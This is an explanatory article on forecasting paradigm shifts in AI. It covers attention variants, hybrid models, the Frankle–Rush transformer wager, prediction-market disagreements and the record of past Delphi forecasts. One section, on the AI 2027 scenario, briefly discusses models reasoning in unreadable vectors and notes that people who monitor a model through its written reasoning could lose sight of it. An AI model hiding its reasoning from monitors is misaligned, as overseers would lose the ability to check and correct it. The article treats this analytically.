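# Forecasting changes of paradigm in AI: choosing indicators and judging whether a structural prediction has come true

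## What a structural claim about AI is, and the forecasting methods in use

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer tunes these parameters by working through examples. Developers have changed how they design and train neural networks several times since 2010, and each change redirected research careers and spending on computer chips. Predicting the next change requires different evidence from predicting how capable AI will become.

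### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast of performance is about how well systems will do some task. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just built a record-breaking network for recognising images, wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets. It was a good forecast, since by 2015 the error rate of such networks had fallen by a further factor of three, as they noted when a journal reissued the paper in 2017.

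A timing forecast puts a date on an event. In 1965, for example, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

A structural claim is a prediction about how developers will build or train AI systems. A public wager in 2022 was about one such claim, that transformers, the dominant design for language models, will have lost that position by 1 January 2027. A structural claim usually has a date, and people may use test scores to settle it, but it is about design. A forecast that error rates will fall is not structural, because it can come true under the old design, a modified one or a new one.

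People often call a change of design a paradigm shift. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared achievements and standards that a scientific community uses to decide which problems matter and what counts as a solution. For Kuhn, a shift follows a crisis in which anomalies accumulate, and it changes both the theories and the standards by which scientists judge them.

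Engineers use "paradigm" more loosely, for any dominant way of doing things. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, wrote of "the old pre-training paradigm" to contrast training a model for longer with giving it more computing time per answer, although developers combine both in the same model. In this sense, a paradigm shift happens when a new way of building or training AI systems replaces the dominant one, even if nobody abandons a theory. Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 language researchers about the arrival of large language models, warned that identifying a paradigm shift in real time is tricky. A shift in the engineering sense is easier to check than a change of theory, because one can at least count how many developers use each design.

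### Architecture, full attention and its cheaper substitutes

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the way information passes between them. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recalculates those lists, and the final output gives a probability for every possible next token. Language model architectures differ mainly in how a layer uses information from one token when it recalculates the list for another.

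The transformer does this with attention. Jakob Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a Google blog post, explained it with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To compute a new list of numbers for "bank", the network compares that word with every other word, gives each a score, and averages all the words, weighted by score. "River" can receive a high score, so that the new numbers for "bank" reflect a riverside rather than a financial institution.

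*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) sets out the calculation. For every token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives the score for that pair. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in the key, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output for each token is the weighted sum of the values. For a whole text, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values.

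In a model that generates text, a full-attention layer compares each token with every token before it, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and a text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million. While generating, the model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with every token.

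In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) removed the quadratic cost of attention by changing the scoring rule and then the order of multiplication, a method called linear attention. They passed queries and keys through a simple function φ and used the product of the results as the score. Leaving aside a normalising step, the output is then (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V, which equals φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV). Computing φ(K)ᵀV first avoids building a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. During generation, the layer keeps a running sum, Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ, and multiplies it by the current token's φ(qᵢ) to get an output. S stays the same size however long the text is, so total cost grows only in proportion to length.

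The substitution changes the attention scores, because a φ that reproduced softmax exactly would need infinitely many dimensions. A fixed-size memory also cannot store every earlier token separately. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported quality close to that of ordinary transformers on image generation and speech recognition, with generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Matching ordinary transformers proved harder in large language models. In *Beyond Standard LLMs* (2025), a survey of alternative designs, Sebastian Raschka writes that the early linear variants lowered accuracy and that no leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) seemed to use them.

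Linear attention came back in 2025 in hybrid models, in which some layers use full attention and others a cheaper mechanism. The cheap layers handle most of the text, and the remaining full-attention layers can retrieve individual earlier tokens exactly. Raschka gives the layer counts for several of them:

| Model | Layers with a cheaper mechanism | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 36 | 12 |
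| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 for every 1 | 1 for every 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 |

The two Nemotron models use Mamba-2, a state-space model that also keeps a running memory of fixed size, for their more efficient layers. By Raschka's formulas, a standard full-attention layer working on 262,000 tokens, the length Qwen3-Next supports, stores about 4,000 times as many numbers as a linear layer. This assumes that both layers have the same number of attention heads and 128 numbers per vector.

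Hybrids complicate structural claims because people disagree about what to call them. Raschka regards Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state-space components, and some other hybrids as state-space models with transformer components, but grants that they could all go in one category. Raschka finds the ratio of layers more informative than the label.

Companies have also moved both toward and away from linear attention. The Chinese company MiniMax used it in its M1 model in June 2025, then returned to full attention in M2 after finding poor accuracy on reasoning and on long exchanges. Alibaba's Qwen team, however, moved its hybrid into the main Qwen3.5 line. Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* (2026), took that as a sign that more hybrids may follow, which is a structural forecast without a date or a number.

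### Training methods

A training method is the procedure developers use to set a network's parameters. Language models usually begin with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

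The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much training alone can change a model. Its researchers took an existing base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded the model only by fixed rules that checked whether the answer matched, the code ran and the format was right. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, stresses that the method needed no human-written examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team built the finished model by starting with a few thousand conversational examples, applying reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the best outputs and other data, and running a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

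Architecture and training can change separately. LLaDA, a text diffusion model, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3, but its developers trained it to fill in masked words anywhere in a text rather than to predict the next word. It would therefore support a forecast of "a new training method" better than a forecast of "a new architecture".

### Benchmarks, capability indexes and time horizons

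A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems directly. The best-known early example is the ImageNet contest, in which every team trained on the same 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and was scored on the same hidden test. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was missing from the system's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification contest, because a test is no longer useful for comparing strong systems when they all get nearly perfect scores.

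A capability index avoids this problem by merging scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability at the same time. It can therefore place an AI model on the scale even if the model has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

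METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a time horizon instead. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself works on them.

### Three past shifts

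Before 2012 most computer-vision researchers believed that a system for recognising objects needed a person to decide in advance how to describe edges, textures and colours. Support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting such descriptions into classes, won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep learning model in either year. In 2012 the Toronto network, AlexNet, reached 15.3% error (16.4% without extra training images) against 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton had promoted neural networks for decades, and Yann LeCun had built small ones of the same type in the 1990s to read handwriting on cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024) finds few architectural differences between LeCun's networks and AlexNet, but labelled images and fast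 chips had become more plentiful. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, had thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact". The organisers' review, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks. The few people who expected this shift had done so for some twenty years, so their view would have been little help in predicting when it would happen.

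In 2017 the leading translation systems were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. Many also used attention. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which dropped the recurrence and kept the attention, so that chips could process all the words of a training sentence at once. Their larger model beat the best earlier systems on a standard English–German test by more than 2 points on the BLEU scale of translation quality, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. One peer reviewer for the conference NIPS (2017) expected a significant impact on language processing "almost instantly". But Thomas McCoy told Quanta Magazine that colleagues on a research team that summer dismissed transformers as "just a flash in the pan", and Christopher Potts of Stanford said the paper "passed me by". The review is better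 evidence that a specialist could see the change coming, because it was written before the outcome was known, while McCoy and Potts were speaking afterwards. Broad adoption took longer, and transformers began breaking records across many language tasks only after Google introduced one called BERT in October 2018.

Until 2024, developers improved language models mostly by pre-training larger ones on more text and then fine-tuning them on human examples and judgements. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* described large-scale reinforcement learning that trained the model to write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. Performance rose with more of this training and with more computing time per answer. Many people in the field had been working towards such a model. In the interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya &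 Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital called combining language models with the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, a champion Go-playing program, a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Sequoia wrote this after the release, though, and it describes a shared ambition, which is weaker than a forecast.

Outsiders were also unsure how OpenAI had done it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed to a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers as a precursor and reported a common belief that o1 had learned from human-written reasoning steps. DeepSeek's results in January 2025 showed that a model did not need them. Developers kept the transformer and pre-training, and added a new stage of training. Whether reasoning models replaced the old way of training depends on how strictly one reads "replacement".

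### Forecasting methods

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it, assuming that whatever produced the trend will continue. The winning ImageNet error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. A straight line through those two points gives about 23% for 2012, well above the error AlexNet achieved that year.

In a Delphi survey, a method the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. The experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of rank and reputation.

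Scenarios are detailed, internally consistent accounts of several ways the future might go. Planners use them to test a decision against each one. Scenarios usually have no probabilities attached, so they can't be scored afterwards.

Horizon scanning is an organised search through papers, patents, funding records and news for early signs of change. It produces a list of developments to watch, but someone still has to judge how strong each one is as evidence.

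In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, each with a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. The organisers score everyone once the answers are known. These tournaments identified "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, if enough money is at stake to justify the effort.

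Forecasters who work with probabilities can also weigh new evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a leading developer would have a 60% chance of switching to a hybrid if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, the ratio is 3. Observing the switch would then multiply the odds of the claim by 3, so odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) would become odds of 3 to 4 (about 43%).

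The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known, by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A lucky guess can get an excellent score on one question, so judging a forecaster's skill requires an average over many questions.

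## Writing a structural claim so that it can be settled

Nobody can compute a Brier score until somebody has decided whether the outcome was a 1 or a 0. With structural claims that decision is often the hard part, since two people can agree on every detail of a model's design and still disagree about whether to call it a transformer. A forecaster can prevent most such disputes by fixing six things, in this order, before giving a probability:

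1. the component that will change, with a rule for telling the old version from the new one;
2. the population of models the claim covers;
3. the threshold, meaning how many of those models must change, or how far the new design must lead;
4. the date, and what must have happened by then (an announcement, a release or a published design);
5. the source that decides;
6. the person who judges borderline cases, and what happens if that person can't tell.

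The best-known wager on the future of the transformer fixed the date and left most of the rest open.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist of the model-training company MosaicML, made a public bet with Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech professor who also worked at Hugging Face. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like" model still holds the "state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing; otherwise Rush wins. This wording appears in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet, where one trader complained that the bet's own web page had no further details. The bet inspired a talk at the MLSys conference, *Do we need Attention?*, whose abstract calls it an "off-hand wager". Frankle looked forward to collecting, but neither bettor mentioned a stake when interviewers brought up the bet.

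Rush explained the No side in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (October 2022). One motive was S4, a state-space model that was doing well on several tasks. Another was a talk Rush had prepared on the previous five years of transformers, in which Rush concluded that nothing important in the core design had changed. The bet was on whether the next five years would go the same way. Rush hoped that someone in a laboratory with a small budget could still invent something radically new, but already expected to lose. Companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid major changes. Chip makers may then build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives even harder to explore.

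Frankle's reasons come from a 2023 interview, Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*. Convolutional networks like AlexNet were still in wide use and recurrent networks had lasted for decades, so Frankle concluded that fundamental improvements in architecture are "really hard to come by". MosaicML had also kept exact, quadratic attention in its own model because promising methods from papers had often disappointed the team when it implemented them. Frankle seems to have held the same view in November 2024, judging by the title of Metacast's *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely* (2024).

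Frankle's argument from history is weaker than it looks, because it shows that architectures stay in use for a long time, while the bet is about which one leads. Recurrent networks were still in use years after transformers had beaten their record in translation. Rush's point about the cost of switching is more relevant to the bet, and it favours Frankle.

### Applying the six choices

The component is the least clear part of the wager, because nobody defined "Transformer-like". One early question was whether the term covers mixture-of-experts models, which split some layers into many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. According to a trader on Manifold who reported asking him, Rush said that such a model counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with state-space layers, but neither bettor gave a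 ruling. Rush was also unsure about a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks. In Frankle's interview, a colleague, Abhinav Venigalla, said that a lot of the bet "hinges on what counts as attention", and wondered who would win if developers replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with something that looked similar. Frankle answered, perhaps not quite seriously, that even a plain fully connected network is a transformer with very simple attention. A claim about a named mechanism, such as full attention, would leave less room for dispute about what counts.

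The wager's population is whichever models hold the records, whatever their size and whether or not anyone can inspect them. Rush pointed out that this differs from asking for the best model with a hundred million parameters, a contest that low-budget experiments can win. The distinction has already mattered for a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), where a summary on the page cites Eagle 7B as having surpassed traditional transformers in benchmark evaluations. Because Eagle 7B has only about 7 billion parameters, its results would hardly count in a bet on the strongest models, though they would count heavily in a bet on small ones.

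"Most benchmarked tasks" sets a threshold but doesn't specify which tasks count. Suppose a transformer leads on six benchmarks out of ten and a rival design leads on the other four. Frankle wins on a simple count, but if four of the six are versions of the same arithmetic test, Rush has a fair objection. The bettors could have named the benchmarks in advance or used a capability index. They also needed a rule for near-ties. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art) resolves as Yes if the result is too close to call, because no other architecture has clearly surpassed the transformer. That default is sensible, since the person predicting a change should have to show that it happened.

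A claim can have a clear deadline without making clear which event has to happen by then. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights (the model's parameters) by 27 July, along with a technical report on the architecture. The outcome of a bet that expired between the announcement and the publication would have depended on whether an announcement was enough. A good rule specifies the day on which the claim must be true and allows some months afterwards for evidence about that day to come out.

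The wager names no leaderboard or other source, and the two bettors are its judges. When asked about diffusion models, Rush planned to talk to Frankle. The host, Christopher Potts, warned that Rush might lose by being "overly generous", while Frankle said that Rush had better be generous. Two friendly academics can probably settle a bet this way, but strangers with money at stake would do better to have a third person judge it and rule on a few hypothetical cases before anyone bets. On Manifold's 2026 question, traders were asking whether Mamba was a transformer after the market had already opened.

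A tighter version of the wager might be that, on 1 January 2027, the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will use full attention in at least one layer. The bet would be settled from the model's published configuration file. A named engineer with no stake would rule on unclear cases by 1 July 2027, and if the engineer could not tell, the bet would be void. This version is easy to settle, but it covers only open-weight models, while Frankle and Rush were betting on the whole field.

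### Why two forecasting sites disagreed

The forecasting site Metaculus opened its question, written by the users will_aldred and elifland, on 14 May 2024, with the same date as the wager and almost the same wording. In October 2024, 13 forecasters together put the chance that transformers would still lead at 72%. The forecast rose to 90% during 2025, with 16 forecasters, and to 98% by October 2025, with 19. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the price implied a 56% chance in August 2025 and had risen only to 64% by April 2026.

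The timing explains little of this difference. The two readings closest in time, from August and October 2025, are 42 points apart. In April 2026 the Manifold price was still 34 points below the Metaculus figure from six months earlier, although it should have been higher because a rival had less time left to appear.

The wording differs only in that Metaculus's question is about "transformer models" and Manifold's is about a "Transformer-like" model. The looser phrase covers more designs, so Manifold's probability should be higher, but it is 64% compared with 98% on Metaculus. Manifold's traders do face an extra risk because their market follows the wager, so they also have to predict how Frankle and Rush will rule on a hybrid. For that risk alone to explain the gap, traders would have to see about a 35% chance that a borderline model leads and that the bettors then rule it out. That seems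 high, given how loosely both bettors have talked about the term.

Low participation probably explains more. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Manifold market grew from 126 traders to 129, and its total volume rose from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money. With so little trading, a price can stay wrong for months. Someone who believed the 98% could have bought at 64% and expected a gain of about 50%, but too few people did so to move the price. One trader who changed sides gave a structural reason for selling a No position, expecting researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

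The Metaculus figure should also be treated with some caution. It comes from only nineteen people, and in 2025 the summary on the question's page still named PaLM (2022) and Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) as the leading models. Even so, 98% is easier to defend than 64% if "transformer" includes hybrids. If it excludes them, neither number is very informative, because outsiders don't know how many of the leading models are hybrids.

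If the judge resolves the question as Yes, a 98% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a 64% forecast gets 0.13. If the judge resolves it as No, they get 0.96 and 0.41. The judge's reading of one adjective could therefore reverse the ranking of the two crowds, even though developers built the same things either way.

### Three definitions tested on Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Two Moonshot models show how much the definition matters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, the 2025 hybrid, with 2.8 trillion parameters instead of 48 billion. The part of K3 that processes text has 93 layers, and 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. The other 24 use gated multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form but still attends to every earlier token, so it counts as full attention.

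Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model keeps the 69 linear layers and changes the other 24 to sparse attention. In each sparse layer, a small learned component called the indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those. At the end of a million-token text, the longest K3 accepts, a full-attention layer attends to about a million positions, and a sparse layer attends to about one in 500 of them.

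| Definition of "transformer-like" | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: every layer that moves information between tokens uses full attention | No (24 of 93 do) | No (none does) |
| Middle: at least one layer uses full attention | Yes (24 do) | No |
| Loose: most of these layers use some kind of attention, including linear and sparse attention | Yes (all 93 do) | Yes (all 93 do) |

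The strict definition is close to how Vaswani and colleagues described their design, a model based "entirely on attention" with no recurrent layers. Kimi Delta Attention carries a state from token to token, as a recurrent layer does. But the strict definition also excludes models that almost everyone would call transformers, such as the recent architectures Raschka mentions in which some layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens.

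Only the middle definition separates the two models, and a forecaster might like it because anyone can check it in a configuration file. But it treats sparse attention as a break with the transformer, even though Vaswani and colleagues already planned to study "local, restricted attention mechanisms" for large inputs. K3.1 Pro's indexer also has to score earlier tokens to choose among them, so an opponent could argue that the model still makes the full comparison in a form that takes less compute. The judge should decide before the bet starts whether an indexer counts as the full comparison.

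The loose definition resembles the one in Manifold's question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can). Under that definition, a model is a transformer if most of the mixing of information between tokens happens through attention. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space layers such as Mamba do not. Hybrids are classified by comparing the numbers of parameters in the relevant layers.

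That line is hard to defend on mathematical grounds. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* notes that linear attention and earlier state-space models had similar equations, and that some people call the whole family linear recurrent models. If a judge put Kimi Delta Attention in that family, only 24 of K3's 93 layers (26%) would count as attention, and K3 would probably fail. The result could therefore depend on the name Moonshot chose for its layer. A forecaster who wants the loose definition should list each permitted mechanism.

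Other people have drawn the boundary elsewhere. In Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, "a significant fusion" of a transformer with other components counts as a new architecture if the model is also significantly better in some important way. K3 might qualify. Under the same rule, mixture-of-experts does not count as a change but diffusion does, even though a diffusion model can have almost the same layers as an ordinary transformer. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* instead lists the parts a model must have, such as multi-head self-attention, and the modifications it may have. Such lists become outdated quickly. For example, K3 has no positional embeddings, which are the usual way of marking where each token stands in the text. A list that required them would exclude K3 over a detail that Frankle and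 Rush never discussed.

The right choice depends on why someone wants the forecast. The move from K3 to K3.1 Pro matters a lot to someone estimating the computation needed on long texts, but little to a buyer of memory chips, who cares about how many keys and values are stored. K3.1 Pro still has to keep those of earlier tokens available because its indexer may select any of them at the next step.

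None of the three verdicts would settle the original wager, because K3 did not lead. Kimi (2026) acknowledged at launch that K3's overall performance trailed that of two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

### When the design is secret

Developers of closed models rarely disclose what layers their models use, so outsiders may be unable to check a structural claim about the strongest systems. Forecasters can deal with this in four ways.

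The best evidence is a specific disclosure by the developer, such as a statement that a model has 20 full-attention layers. This can settle a question, but an advertisement for "a new architecture" is too vague. The AGI market on Manifold nevertheless relies on marketing when public information is not enough. It counts a model as a transformer if its developers describe it as one, and as something else if they market it as an alternative. This rule gives an answer in more cases, but the answer depends on the developer's label rather than the model's design, and there is no answer if the company stays silent.

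Leaks can supply missing details about a model's design, but people bet on rumours as well as facts. A workable rule might require an authentic internal document or reports from two news organisations with separate sources. It also needs a closing date, because former employees may reveal the design years after people have lost interest in the bet.

The third kind of evidence is serving behaviour, meaning how a model's response time and price change as texts grow longer. Because compute grows quadratically with text length in full attention but not in linear attention, a tester could send prompts of 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens at quiet hours and fit a curve to the delay before the first word. A clear quadratic term in that curve would be evidence of full attention somewhere in the model.

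The curve would not reveal how much full attention the model uses, because a hybrid with a few full-attention layers produces the same shape as a smaller model made entirely of them. The absence of a curve is ambiguous too, since the company may have put more chips on long requests or used sparse attention. Prices are even less informative. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens for K3 and $0.30 when it can reuse stored results from an earlier request, and it reports that more than 90% of input in coding work gets the lower price. At 90%, the average would be $0.57. An outsider who saw only that average could mistake the reuse of stored results for a cheaper architecture. Serving behaviour can therefore be a reason to adjust a probability, but it shouldn't be used to settle a bet.

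The fourth way is to agree on a judge, such as an auditor, who could inspect the design and answer one yes-or-no question about it without revealing anything else. The developer can refuse access, so the bettors should decide beforehand how to treat a refusal. Voiding the bet is fairer than counting a refusal for either side, because companies have commercial reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to the claim.

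### The *AI 2027* prediction about reasoning in vectors

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, contains a structural prediction that is especially hard to check. In March 2027, the fictional leading company OpenBrain starts letting its models reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read, as well as in writing.

A model that reasons in vectors rather than text could pass more information from one step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers has room for 64,000 bits. The usual worry is that people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning would lose much of what they read.

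The claim "Models will reason in vectors" is too loose, since every transformer already computes with vectors and passes them between tokens through the KV cache. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as an output token. The prediction is that developers will remove this bottleneck by feeding a late layer's vector into an early layer at the next step.

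K3 is a useful test of that wording. Its linear layers carry a memory from token to token, but each layer has its own memory. Its "attention residuals" let a layer use the outputs of several others, but only those below it. K3 does not count as reasoning in vectors under the precise wording, but it does under the loose one, as does every transformer since 2017.

The remaining choices are harder. OpenBrain is fictional, so a forecaster has to name real companies and say whether one of them is enough. In the scenario, the company uses its strongest models internally before releasing them, and a claim that covers internal models is nearly impossible to check from outside. One possible version is that, by 31 March 2027, at least one of three named companies will use this kind of feedback in normal operation in its most capable released model. This is narrower than the scenario's claim, and if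 the answer is No, the companies might still be using such feedback internally.

Readable reasoning would not refute the claim, because a model could write text and also pass vectors, and the text a user sees may be a summary. A sharp fall in the number of reasoning tokens per problem, at equal accuracy, would suggest the claim is true, but better training could produce the same fall. Settling the claim would require disclosure by the company or an audit. Companies have some reason to disclose, since researchers who rely on reading a model's reasoning would want to know if part of it had become unreadable.

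### Claims with no test attached

Some structural claims can't be settled even with full access to every model, because the people who made them never said what would count against them. The most common is the claim that language models are a "dead end". A Manifold market grew out of a dispute over this claim. Its description reports the view of someone who rejects the phrase but thinks AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning (learning new things after training ends) or better memory. This person still expects large foundation models to be a key component of the final system.

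Suppose a capable system is built around a transformer, with a new kind of memory attached. Someone who had called language models a dead end would claim to have been right because the system needed the new memory, and an opponent would claim the same because it still uses a transformer. Nothing in the system's design could prove either of them wrong.

The market's resolution criteria, which its creator labels as AI-generated and gives low weight, do not help much. The market resolves as Yes if there is "credible evidence" that AGI needed no fundamentally new architecture or breakthrough beyond transformers. But whether developers needed a component depends on what would have happened without it. If they used a new memory component, they might have succeeded without it a year later, and inspecting the finished system cannot rule that out.

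To settle a claim that language models are a "dead end", it helps to ask the person making it what they expect never to see. The phrase has at least two readings, which need different evidence. One is that language models will stop improving at some kind of work. This is a forecast of performance, so the two sides can agree on the tasks and a deadline, and have someone with no stake in the outcome grade the results. They also have to agree on which additions still leave a system a "language model", or the critic can disqualify any success afterwards. Tools such as a calculator or a search engine are an obvious case to decide first.

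If the phrase means that developers will abandon the design, it is a structural claim, and the six choices apply to it. One version would be that the most capable public system on 1 January 2030 will contain no network that its developers trained mainly to predict the next token of text. The developer's disclosure could settle that claim, or an auditor could if the developer says nothing. A critic who accepts neither version and offers no other has expressed an opinion about research priorities, which may be a good one but can't be scored as a forecast.

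## What past technology foresight exercises got right and wrong

Researchers have scored several collections of old technology forecasts and found accuracy rates from 3% to 89%. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the spread comes from differences in scoring. Few of the forecasts had written resolution criteria, so the scorers had to decide decades later what the forecasters had meant.

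### Panels of experts

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published the first well-known Delphi forecast, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. About 80 experts, in six panels, answered four rounds of questionnaires on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space travel. For each event, the report gave the median year the experts predicted.

The report had no scoring rule, and its forecasts varied in accuracy. The experts expected widely accessible central data stores by about 1980, and companies were already selling access to online databases in the early 1970s. They expected automatic language translators in the early 1970s, which was decades too soon, and controlled fusion power in the mid-1980s, but fusion still supplies no electricity to any grid. RAND itself later published a critique of the method, *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) called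 conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique".

Japan has the longest record. Its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking experts when they expect hundreds of specific developments, which it calls topics. In 2009 twelve expert panels went back over the first five surveys and marked each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. According to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, they put about 70% in the first two groups. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) breaks down the results about 20 years after each survey:

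| Survey | Topics in the survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics realised at least in part is about as high for 1992 as for 1971, but the fully realised share is almost two-thirds lower. The apparent success rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as "partly" realised, and the panels used that label generously. A 1992 topic, "artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain", was expected in 2017. The panels marked it as partly realised by the end of 2009, before deep learning had won its first ImageNet contest.

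The panels also didn't compare the expected year with the actual one, because they often couldn't say exactly when a topic had been realised. A topic realised ten years late could therefore count as a success. *The 5th Technology Forecast*, from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), included the first official check, which assessed 530 of the 644 topics from 1971 and found that 64% had been realised at least in part. It covered the topics due before 1991 and, it seems, later ones only if they had already been realised. This would raise the success rate, because the later topics could add successes but not failures.

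Yokoo criticizes the method because a median hides the few experts who expect a breakthrough early. In the sixth survey, the experts predicted that scientists would clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. They filled in the questionnaire just before February 1997, when the announcement of Dolly the sheep showed that scientists had already done it.

### Lists of predictions, scored by judges

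The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 "very likely" technical innovations for the rest of the century in *The Year 2000* (1967). In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the 100 passed (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

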